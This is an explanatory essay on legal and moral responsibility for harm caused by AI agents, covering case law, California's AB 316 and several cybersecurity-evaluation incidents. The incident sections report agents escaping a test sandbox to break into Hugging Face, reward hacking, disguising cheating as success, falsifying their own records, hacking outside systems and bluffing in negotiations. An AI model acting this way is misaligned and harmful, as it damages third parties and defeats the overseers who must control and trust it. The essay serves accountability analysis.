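Sanctions on AI systems could also shield the people responsible for them from liability. Leibo and colleagues recall that Roman slave owners could give a slave a separate fund for doing business, which capped the owner's liability at the value of the fund. They suggest that AI agents might likewise have to hold capital or insurance. But if a company gives an agent $10,000 for work that could cause $1 million of damage, a cap would leave the victims to bear most of the loss. Sanctioning the system makes sense when no person or company can be held liable, but if one can, the sanction should add to that liability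 rather than replace it.

### Are some gaps welcome?

The philosopher John Danaher disagrees in part with the replies so far, which assume that responsibility gaps are bad. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports his view that gaps can sometimes be desirable because they relieve people of the burden of tragic choices. For example, if a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it equally, whoever chooses between them will let someone die, and may feel guilty for years despite having done nothing wrong. If a machine chose, nobody would have to carry that burden.

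Danaher has also described a harm that arises when nobody is to blame. In what he calls a "retribution gap", people harmed by a robot want to see someone punished but find no suitable person. The two views are compatible, because relief for the doctor can mean frustration for the dead patient's family. Which matters more may depend on whether a better choice was available. There was none in the ventilator case, but there is one for most missing details. When an agent deletes the wrong folder, somebody could have prevented the mistake, and calling it a tragic choice would excuse whoever failed to do so.

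Even a welcome responsibility gap should be narrow. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* also summarises Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's distinction between gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which roughly means taking care to prevent harm. Danaher's argument supports at most a gap in culpability. Relieving doctors of guilt gives the hospital no reason to stop explaining how the machine chooses or checking that it treats patients fairly. Somebody must also have decided what the machine should count as equal need, and that decision can be badly wrong without involving a tragic choice, as the cost-based scores for Black patients showed.

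## Who was responsible when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test?

In July 2026 a real case raised the same questions as Matthias's and Sparrow's imaginary cases of the robot dog and the aircraft. Hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. They were trying to pass a cybersecurity test, and many had a task that was probably impossible.

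### What the test measured and what it rewarded

OpenAI measures how well a new model can attack computer systems so that it can decide which safeguards the model needs. One of its tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the test should show whether a model can find and exploit a software weakness by itself, not whether it can get the answer some other way. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work because they would have hidden what the models could do.

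An agent passed a task by submitting a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into its target. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's automatic scorer apparently checked the flag but not how the agent had obtained it. If so, the test was misspecified, since an agent that got the flag some other way would also have passed.

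The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model, which did most of the damage. They reached the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and July 13 they entered Hugging Face's live systems and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on July 20.

### OpenAI's explanation

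OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The ExploitGym paper had warned that some tasks might be impossible, since it isn't always easy to tell whether an attacker could actually use a given weakness. OpenAI's investigation found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, though some of these may be very hard rather than impossible.

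Agents that got stuck rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try methods outside the task. Some left notes for each other in a shared internal service, and the notes grew into a message board. Of the tasks that agents discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved tasks, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

An impossible task did not by itself make an agent join in. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 1,200 used the board. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly, at least 4,000 agents had an unsolved one, so most of those never joined. Persistence probably explains part of why some agents joined and others didn't, because OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason took part more often.

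OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded similar conduct. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and earned a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular update time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time, which also earned a reward. Both kinds of behaviour became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. OpenAI discovered this only when it reviewed its records after the break-in. It adds that acceptable shortcuts are hard to separate from unacceptable ones in training, because a good agent should often find shortcuts.

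### What the agents were trying to find out

Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They concluded that about 700 agents took part in the attack, mainly to understand the scorer. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on stealing and describes agents that cheated by looking for solutions online.

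METR's explanation fits the circumstances better. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce any task's flag, so they had little reason to steal flags. But they had read ExploitGym's paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They spent days looking for a way to make cheating look like honest success, and they attacked Hugging Face to find clues about how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, the check they were trying to defeat did not exist, and they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

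The agents understood the task, though they were wrong about how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside the scope of their tasks and joined in anyway, which makes it reward hacking rather than an interpretation error. Adding the missing check would have corrected the misspecification, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the break-in, because the agents already behaved as though the check was there.

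METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI set the period METR could examine and could remove non-public information, although METR says the text notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and it describes these agents as often unreliable. It did not examine the models' training, so the only evidence that they were rewarded for cheating is OpenAI's own account. There is little reason to doubt that account, since it makes OpenAI look worse.

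### Who could have prevented it?

ExploitGym supplied the impossible tasks unintentionally and had warned users about them. OpenAI could have removed every task that no model had solved, but those tasks show whether a new model is better than the old ones. It could also have kept them and given agents an accepted way to report that a task seemed impossible. A case at Anthropic suggests that this matters. In a later review of its own incidents, the company describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

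As the evaluator, OpenAI also chose the agents' instructions. After the incident, it repeated the test with the system prompt and surrounding program from Codex, its coding product, which encourage agents to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to as little as 1% of its earlier level, or less. This large drop suggests that elaborating the instructions helps, though OpenAI also changed the surrounding program. The agents in July already knew that the attack was out of scope, so the longer instructions must have done more than tell them where the limit was.

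OpenAI developed the research model, training it to persist and to work with other agents, and rewarding it for getting around obstacles. OpenAI may not have known about these particular rewards, but it knew that reward hacking was common and describes fighting it as a constant effort. It had monitored the written reasoning of its internal coding agents but had paid less attention to research runs like these. According to OpenAI, the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

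OpenAI also had several chances to stop the agents:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On July 5, after agents had overloaded the service, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.
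- On July 8, agents reached the internet through a different weakness in the same service.

OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet appreciate the message board's significance, although other staff had identified it more than a week earlier. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signs could have prompted an earlier response. Hindsight is a weak excuse for the decision on June 27, when staff considered stopping the run and decided against it. By July 7, OpenAI knew that agents in this test had already attacked this service, which is more specific than foreseeing that agents "might do something harmful." It could have kept the test switched off until it had a safer environment. Its planned reforms include settling who has the authority to pause or end such activity.

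The models were a cause of the break-in, but they cannot have duties or deserve blame, according to Porter and colleagues. Their conduct still matters for judging OpenAI. Agents researched ways to alter their own records, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records it evaluated. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers rather than the automatic graders. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all use of the research model, which protects other people from the model but does not hold anyone responsible for the break-in.

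### Misaligned behaviour, a faulty test or a security failure

People can describe the incident in at least three ways, and each description draws attention to different people.

| Name | Facts that support it | Whom it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour | Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and went ahead | The OpenAI staff who trained the models |
| Faulty test | Some tasks were probably impossible, and the scorer apparently ignored how agents got the flag | ExploitGym's authors and the OpenAI staff who ran the test |
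| Security failure | The isolation failed, and earlier alerts did not stop the test | OpenAI's security staff and the maker of the flawed software |

The descriptions also suggest different remedies. Retraining the models would not fix the test, and improving the test would not secure the environment. OpenAI's plan covers training, monitoring, security and incident response, so in practice the company accepts more than one of the descriptions.

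For anyone outside OpenAI, the choice of name makes little difference to who should answer for the harm. OpenAI trained the models, set the test and ran the environment, so it occupied nearly every one of Hilbert's layers, and a different name would shift most of the responsibility only between departments within the company.

OpenAI describes the incident as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario", but "outlier" is hard to accept after the events of May and June. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These cases probably varied a good deal in seriousness, but after more than 80 of them OpenAI can't treat the next one as a surprise.

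### When another company runs the test

The name matters more when one company trains a model and another tests it. On August 5, 2026, Meta announced that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the independent company running the test, which had accidentally given the model internet access. Anews' *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026) adds that Meta learned of the breach from Irregular and promised a full account once it had the facts.

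Irregular did not dispute that the environment was at fault. According to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Irregular told Reuters that the incident was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, and that the model had not broken out of a sandbox. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to get past the barriers around them.

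An open connection explains how Meta's model could reach another company, but not why it attacked one. Meta had built the model and chosen the evaluator. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta that acknowledges Irregular's mistake, but its questions are about Meta's own safeguards, containment and monitoring, and the company's rules for approving weaker guardrails during tests. Meta could have managed all of these regardless of how Irregular set up its machines.

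Anthropic, which had used the same evaluator, handled blame differently. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the instructions wrongly stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. They also didn't specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic called the cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", but said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

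Anthropic later changed its mind and called the behavior misalignment, because its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It had rerun parts of the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and made it clearer to the model that it was on the real internet. The model still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

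Anthropic had new evidence for this change, which also affected who was responsible. Irregular shares responsibility for an operational failure, but only Anthropic is responsible for Claude's training. Both descriptions are true. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and also that Claude should behave well when isolation fails. Clearer instructions would also have helped, at least with Claude Opus 4.7, which went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised it. In the statement about its own case, Meta mentions only Irregular's part, which leaves open whether Meta's training was also at fault.

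### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit organisation, sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws, arguing that AI developers can't escape the consequences of unsafe conduct by claiming that "an AI did it". In late September, National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was vigorously defending the suit. OpenAI pointed out that it had published its findings, slowed its AI development and held back a model that failed its safety standards. Those steps may show that OpenAI took the incident seriously afterwards, but they don't bear on whether the break-in was unlawful.

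In the same week, Florida requested a temporary injunction in a case that the state had begun in June, as Sutton reported in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) on September 28. National Law Review incorrectly describes this request as a second suit. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state. He cites the break-in mainly as evidence that OpenAI can't control its products, and most of what he seeks is unrelated to how OpenAI tests its models.

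California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a suit on November 16 that deals more directly with the test. He claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community, and that the company misled people about its safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety and rejected talk of "rogue AI systems run amok".

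The state is asking for a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 or so losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe only about $200,000 in penalties. The court might count differently, for example by treating misleading statements as separate violations, but the order and the surrender of profits are likely to matter more than the penalties.

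OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Meta and Anthropic cases give this some support. But if every lab has identified the problem, OpenAI could have foreseen it, just as Optum could have foreseen the fault in a cost measure that its whole industry used. By November 17, no court had ruled on California's allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

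## Can a company blame the system's autonomy or the specification it was given?

A company whose AI system has caused harm may argue that the system acted on its own, or that the company only followed a specification. The non-profit suing OpenAI expected the first argument when it objected to developers claiming that "an AI did it". Optum's parent came close to the second in defending its cost model, although Optum had chosen the target itself. Courts have already heard both arguments in cases about employees who exceeded their orders and builders who followed bad plans.

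### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. A chatbot there said passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of getting a ticket, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt paid full price and applied for the reduced fare within the week. The airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but wouldn't refund the difference. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

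Air Canada argued before a tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, replied that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. His description is often misattributed to the airline, for example in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

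Even with that argument rejected, Moffatt still had to show that the airline had been careless. Rivers found that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada hadn't told him what kind of chatbot it was, so the decision gives little idea of what reasonable care would involve. An airline that could prove it had tested its chatbot on thousands of questions about fares might win a similar case without claiming that the chatbot acted alone. The law firm Jones Walker points out in a commentary on Mondaq that the decision doesn't bind US courts.

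The Business Times article, by the chief technology officer of Singapore's government technology agency, describes a harder case. A woman tells her AI assistant to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the assistant hacks into it and leaks other people's personal information. Its written reasoning shows that it would normally have checked with her, but it decided that she was asleep and that the class might fill up.

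### Agent or instrument?

US agency law makes people answer for those who act on their behalf. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of that law, an agent has to consent to act for somebody else and under their control, as another law firm's commentary on Mondaq explains. A program can't consent as a person does, so it doesn't fit the definition well. It is easier to see it as an instrument that a person or company uses. (The "agent" can also be a company. One US court has allowed a claim that Workday, which supplies hiring software, acted as an agent of the employers who used it.)

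In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that a company is usually bound by what its software does, however a court describes the software. US statutes on electronic contracts already let software make a deal that no human has reviewed, because the decision to use the software supplies the necessary intent. If a court instead compares the software to an employee, the company is liable for what the software does in the course of its job.

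The choice matters more when a system does something far outside its instructions. An employer usually isn't liable if an employee abandons the job for purposes of their own, which lawyers call a frolic. *Acting with AI* (2026) compares an AI system that drifts from its task to such an employee, and also to a defective product whose maker is liable without proof of carelessness. On that view, the woman who wanted a place in the class might escape liability for the hacking, and the victims would have a claim against whoever supplied the assistant.

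But the assistant hacked the server to get her into the class. It didn't have its own purposes the way a delivery driver who goes off to the beach does. Gervais and Nay suggest that a broad system prompt may define a broad job, which includes everything the system does to carry it out. That makes the frolic argument hard to use for most of the failures described so far, including the break-in at Hugging Face, because the systems were pursuing a task somebody had given them.

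### What California's AB 316 bars

A California statute, AB 316, bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The statute, now California Civil Code section 1714.46, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff.

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell introduced the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) in January 2025. The original text covered those who developed or used a system but not those who modified one, and it did not list the arguments that defendants could still make. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the Senate clarified in September how the bill affected other defences and evidence. The governor signed the bill in October, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

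Suppose someone whose data leaked in the midnight-class case sues the assistant's supplier in California. The supplier's possible arguments would fare roughly as follows.

| The supplier's argument | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The assistant decided to do this by itself | Barred |
| Nobody could reasonably have expected an assistant to hack a server | Open, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The data had already leaked before the assistant arrived | Open, as evidence about causation |
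| The server's owner had left it unprotected | Open, as evidence of someone else's fault |
| We tested the assistant carefully before selling it | Open, if the claim is for negligence |

The arguments still open to a company resemble the premises of Matthias's responsibility gap, which were that the makers of a learning machine can't control it or foresee what it will do. A company can still try to prove these things, but it can't rely on the system's autonomy as proof. The supplier might therefore present much of the same evidence without arguing that the system was autonomous, for example by showing that the assistant had never attacked anything in testing.

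AB 316 probably matters most for causation. A stranger's deliberate crime can sometimes break the legal link between a person's carelessness and an injury, and without AB 316 a company might have claimed that an AI system's decision does the same. AB 316 also lets a defendant shift part of the fault to another "person or entity". Unless courts decide that a model is an entity, the supplier can ask a jury to assign part of the fault to the server's owner, but not to the assistant.

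Krell called the measure "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025). It is simple, but Jones Walker is right that it is also narrow, since it doesn't make anyone liable without fault. Its power will depend on how broadly courts describe the harm that a company should have foreseen. Few people would have expected an assistant to hack a server to book a class, but after July 2026 any supplier should expect that a persistent agent might break into a system that blocks it.

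### Five reasons to treat a system's conduct as intentional

Some legal rules depend on whether somebody acted intentionally. Gervais and Nay argue that courts have never needed direct access to a person's mind to decide this. Courts infer intent from behaviour, and they attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. They could therefore also treat an AI system's conduct as intentional and hold the people or companies behind it responsible. The system would not become a legal person or owe anything.

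Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to do this. The right-hand column applies them to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

| Factor | Why it matters | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The system chose steps that nobody had given it | Nobody told the agents to attack the company |
| Goal persistence | Courts infer purpose from people who adapt and keep trying | The agents looked for ways around the scorer for days |
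| Inducement of reliance | The designers invited people to trust the system | Hugging Face had not relied on the agents |
| Opacity | If nobody can reconstruct a decision, requiring proof of human intent may defeat every claim | Many records of their reasoning survive, though agents falsified some |
| Deployment context | Risky settings and vulnerable users justify a lower threshold | A cyber test with the usual safeguards off |

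At least three of the five factors favour treating the break-in as intentional. The factors have no fixed weights, and Jones Walker notes that they aren't yet part of any recognised legal test. But they reverse the autonomy defence, because the case for attributing a system's conduct to the company gets stronger the further the system departs from its instructions on its own initiative.

However, only autonomy and persistence describe how the system behaved. Reliance and context concern choices that people made about it. Opacity is a problem of evidence, since a system doesn't become more purposeful because nobody can explain it. The list therefore works better as a set of reasons for holding a company liable than as a test of intent. This may not trouble Gervais and Nay, who regard legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility.

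Their own experiments show why the difference matters. In 50 trials, an AI agent had to build a small web server while the researchers introduced failures such as missing files and blocked permissions. The agent changed its methods but kept the same goal. This is good evidence that it was aiming at a working server, but it would not show that any damage it caused along the way was intentional. A second experiment is closer to the legal problem. Pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and made up budget limits that were not in their instructions. Inventing these limits was dubious, but it was part of the agents' strategy, and a company that sends such an agent to negotiate can expect it to bluff.

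### When a law requires a guilty mind

Intent is harder to attribute when a statute requires that a person had it. A law might apply, for example, only to someone who knowingly enters a computer system without permission. OpenAI's agents recognised that their attack was outside the task, but the company didn't link the break-in to them until a week after it ended. AB 316 probably wouldn't help a plaintiff here, because a company that says "none of our staff knew" is denying something the plaintiff has to prove, not blaming the system's autonomy.

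Gervais and Nay don't want courts to attribute a guilty mind to the model, since nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it. A court also can't simply assume that the developer had one. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October 2026 warned against inferring criminal intent just because a company's agent broke the law.

An earlier Singapore case, Quoine v B2C2, was easier. Trading software made cryptocurrency deals at 250 times the market rate after a glitch, and the court asked what the software's programmer had intended. According to the Business Times article, this worked because the software followed its code exactly. The programmers of an AI agent may have had no intention either way about a step they never imagined.

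For crimes, Gervais and Nay look instead to recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Courts would then ask what people knew when they chose to release or run the system, rather than what they wanted when it caused harm. Courts can also treat people who deliberately avoid learning something as if they knew it, which could apply to a company that refuses to test an agent because it fears the results. Neither recklessness nor deliberate avoidance is enough under every statute. Recklessness does not satisfy a law that requires knowledge, so Gervais and Nay suggest that legislatures might create separate offences for recklessly deploying dangerous systems, even when no harm follows.

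A company's knowledge may also be scattered among its staff. At OpenAI, different staff noticed different warning signs in the weeks before the break-in. Courts sometimes add together what several employees knew and attribute the total to the company. This is fair where a company has kept its departments apart to avoid knowing too much. It fits recklessness less well, because it is hard to say that somebody consciously ignored a risk when no single person had put the facts together.

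### The builder who followed the plans

The law on the other excuse, that a company only followed its specification, is clearest in construction. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Spearin* (1918), a builder named Spearin had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800. The government's plans required him to move part of a sewer that crossed the site, and they specified the new section's size, material and position. He built it as specified. About a year later, heavy rain and a high tide burst the new section and flooded the works. A dam in a connecting sewer had forced the water back, and none of the plans showed the dam. Spearin refused to continue unless the government took responsibility, and the Navy cancelled his contract.

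A builder who agrees to a fixed price normally bears the cost of unexpected difficulties. But the Court held that an owner who prescribes the details implicitly promises that they will work, and it upheld an award of $141,180.86 to Spearin. His contract required him to inspect the site and check the plans, but that didn't make him responsible for judging whether the sewer was adequate.

Later courts developed this into a distinction between design and performance specifications, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit restated in *Sheffield Korte Joint Venture v. Secretary of the Army* (2025). A design specification sets out how to do the work and allows no deviation, so the owner is responsible for its faults. If the specification sets only the result, it is a performance specification, and the contractor is responsible for the method. A key factor in classifying a specification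 is how much discretion it leaves the contractor. In *Sheffield Korte*, Army drawings seemed to show one central stormwater system, but the contract left the details to the builder and required it to follow local rules, under which it had to build many small features instead. The builder lost its $1.8 million claim and had to return $418,406.

A single contract can make the client responsible for some specifications and the contractor for others. In *Balfour Beatty Construction, LLC v. GSA* (2025), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, a government agency had supplied a design that was about 30% complete and hired a builder to finish it. One drawing required the builder to match the existing foundations, which were 18 inches thick. The court held that this requirement was definite enough to make the government responsible for it. The ventilation requirements stated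 only a result, so the builder bore the extra cost of meeting them. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Who bears the risk of errors in design-build bridging documents* (2025) reports that only a handful of decisions in 30 years have dealt with such partial designs, and that most have favoured the builder.

Courts commonly read an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it, since that party could have been clearer. But a contractor who notices, or should have noticed, an obvious conflict may have to ask about it before signing. The board that first heard Balfour's case ruled that Balfour should have asked, because the government's own calculations called for 24 inches of concrete instead of 18. The appeal court disagreed, and added that the slab eventually had to be between 43 and 53 inches thick. Even if Balfour had asked and the government had chosen 24 inches, the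 design would still have been badly wrong.

### When the plans injure someone else

*Spearin* determines whether the owner or the builder pays. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988) concerns someone who was not a party to the contract. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived the impact of a crash at sea but drowned. His father claimed that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, and a jury awarded him $725,000.

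By five votes to four, the Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a faulty design if three conditions hold:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

The Court required precise approval and conformity to ensure that an official had considered the feature in question. It also required a warning, because a supplier could otherwise protect itself by keeping quiet about a danger. It then sent the case back so that the lower court could clarify whether a jury might find that Sikorsky, the helicopter's maker, had failed to meet the conditions.

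Two of the Court's examples show the limits. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the maker can still add a safety feature that state law requires, so it has no excuse for leaving the feature out. If the government orders standard helicopters by model number, it hasn't chosen how their hatches open. In much the same way, a business that picks a language model from a catalogue has approved the purchase but not the model's tendency to meet deadlines at the expense of other people's data.

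Justice Brennan, dissenting, objected that official approval might be no more than a "rubber stamp" from someone who hadn't noticed the defect or couldn't have recognised it. The same objection applies to AI, because a manager may approve pages of instructions without testing them. The defence rests on the federal government's special interest in buying equipment, so an ordinary AI developer couldn't rely on it. Its conditions are still a sensible test of whether to believe a company that says it followed the specification.

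### One instruction in two versions

None of these decisions concerns AI, so they apply to an AI agent's instructions only by analogy. *Acting with AI* draws a related analogy by applying the legal test for independent contractors, which is based on who controls the work, to cases where a person and an AI system plan together.

Suppose an online shop needs more space in its customer database. It could tell an AI agent, "Delete every account that nobody has used for two years." Or it could say only, "Free up space in the customer database by Friday." Either way, the agent deletes the accounts unused for two years, some of which held gift card balances.

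| Instruction | If the developer is like a contractor | If the agent is like the shop's employee |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | The shop answers, because it chose the method | The shop answers, because the agent did its job |
| Bare | The developer answers, because its agent chose the method | The shop answers, because it delegated the choice |

The comparisons give different results for the bare instruction. Gervais and Nay stress that in agency law, a company that delegates broad discretion bears the risk of how its agent uses it, while under the rules that grew out of *Spearin*, discretion moves the risk to the contractor. This conflict is limited, because the two rules apply to different people's claims. A customer who has lost $50 can claim it from the shop, where she left the money. The shop can then try to recover the $50 from the developer, and its claim is stronger if the developer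 had offered to supply a result instead of just a tool.

With the detailed instruction, the developer could argue that it met the conditions in *Boyle*, since the shop wrote a precise rule and the agent followed it. The developer would still have to show that it had told the shop about the risks it knew of. If the developer's tests had shown that the agent deletes accounts without checking for balances, and it hadn't warned the shop, the shop's wording shouldn't be enough to excuse it.

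A third version might read, "Delete every account that nobody has used for two years, but don't affect customers' money." The two halves conflict when an unused account has a balance. The shop drafted the instruction, which counts against it. But anyone looking at the account would see the conflict, and a competent contractor would stop and ask.

### Where the comparison with contractors fails

A contractor reads the plans, sets a price that reflects the risk, and then chooses a method. The developer of a general-purpose agent has probably never seen the shop's instruction, and the model, rather than anyone on the developer's staff, chooses how to free up space, based on tendencies it acquired in training. Holding the developer to a contractor's standard would treat it as having agreed to a job it had never heard of. It is fairer to ask how the developer prepared the agent for bare instructions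 in general, since it can test this before any customer arrives. A developer that advertises its agent for open-ended work is closer to a contractor, because it has invited customers to leave the method to the agent.

Detailed instructions also leave an AI agent more discretion than the plans left Spearin. Tests by Ji and colleagues showed that an agent may do more than the task requires even when the instruction names the exact object. The shop should answer for a bad rule about unused accounts, but not for an agent that follows the rule and then also deletes the backups.

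A builder's duty to ask is harder to apply to an agent. A builder can telephone the owner, but an agent can ask only if its training and the surrounding program allow it, and asking is useful only if somebody is there to reply. Nobody was there to reply in the tests by Huang and colleagues. So the duty has to fall on the companies, before the agent starts work. The developer should build an agent that asks about obvious conflicts, and the deployer should arrange for someone to answer. If the shop runs the agent overnight with questions turned off, it can't fairly complain that the agent failed to raise one. Asking doesn't always help, as Balfour's foundations show. If the shop's staff had forgotten that unused accounts could hold gift-card money, they would have told the agent to go ahead.

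The warning condition in *Boyle* depends on what the supplier knew, and a model may detect a danger that nobody at its developer has noticed. Suppose the agent writes in its reasoning that some of the accounts hold money, and deletes them anyway. If a contractor's foreman had noticed a similar problem, a court could attribute that knowledge to the firm. Attributing a model's written reasoning to its developer in the same way would give developers a strong reason to build agents that report dangers to the customer, but it would also treat developers as knowing things that no human had read.

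## How do laws and contracts divide liability between developers and deployers?

In a hypothetical example, a housing company uses an AI agent to control the heating in 400 rented flats and tells it to "turn the heating down in empty flats". The agent counts a flat as empty once its sensors have detected no movement for 12 hours. One tenant, Mrs Lind, has been in bed with flu for a day, and the only sensor in her flat is in the hallway. The agent turns her heating down on a January night, and she is hospitalised with hypothermia.

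This is an interpretation error, since "empty" could reasonably mean that nobody has moved lately or that the tenant is away. Laws mostly determine whether Mrs Lind can claim from the developer, the housing company (the deployer) or both. Contracts often determine which company bears the loss in the end.

### What each company knows and controls

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how knowledge is scattered among the companies behind an AI system. Developers know their models' limits and usual failures, but not how customers will use them. Businesses that adapt a model for a particular setting are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they work closest to where the harm occurs. The organisation that finally uses the system understands its own purpose best, but may never hear about failures that the developer has already found.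 (Reed and colleagues call the adapting business the "deployer" and the final organisation the "user". In the terms used here, the final organisation is the deployer.)

The developer of the heating agent may know from its tests that the agent tends to guess instead of asking, but it doesn't know about the hallway sensors. The housing company knows where the sensors are and that many tenants are elderly, but it doesn't know that the agent guesses. What either one knows would not alarm anyone much on its own.

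Reed and colleagues give several reasons why such knowledge doesn't reach the people who need it. Companies keep some of it confidential. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several companies' technologies work together. A duty to share information would help with confidentiality but not with a danger that nobody has noticed. Someone would have had to test the agent with the sensors in place to find the problem in Mrs Lind's flat, and the housing company was best placed to do that.

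Control is also divided, because the housing company set the goal but nobody at either company decided that 12 hours without movement meant a flat was empty.

General-purpose models widen the gap between developers and deployers. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that developers can build such a model without knowing how others will adapt it, and others can adapt it without knowing how it was built. Optum couldn't have claimed such ignorance about its health-risk score, because it had trained the algorithm on one target and knew that hospitals would use the scores to select patients.

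### What 1,901 incidents show about the two roles

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, studied how companies' roles relate to the risks they disclose. They compared 9,001 AI incidents from public databases with the filings in which US-listed companies must tell investors about important risks. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after. The researchers used AI models for most of the labelling and checked samples by hand.

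In the study, a "provider" is a company that develops a system and supplies it under its own name. Some incidents have no provider or no deployer, or nobody knows who it was.

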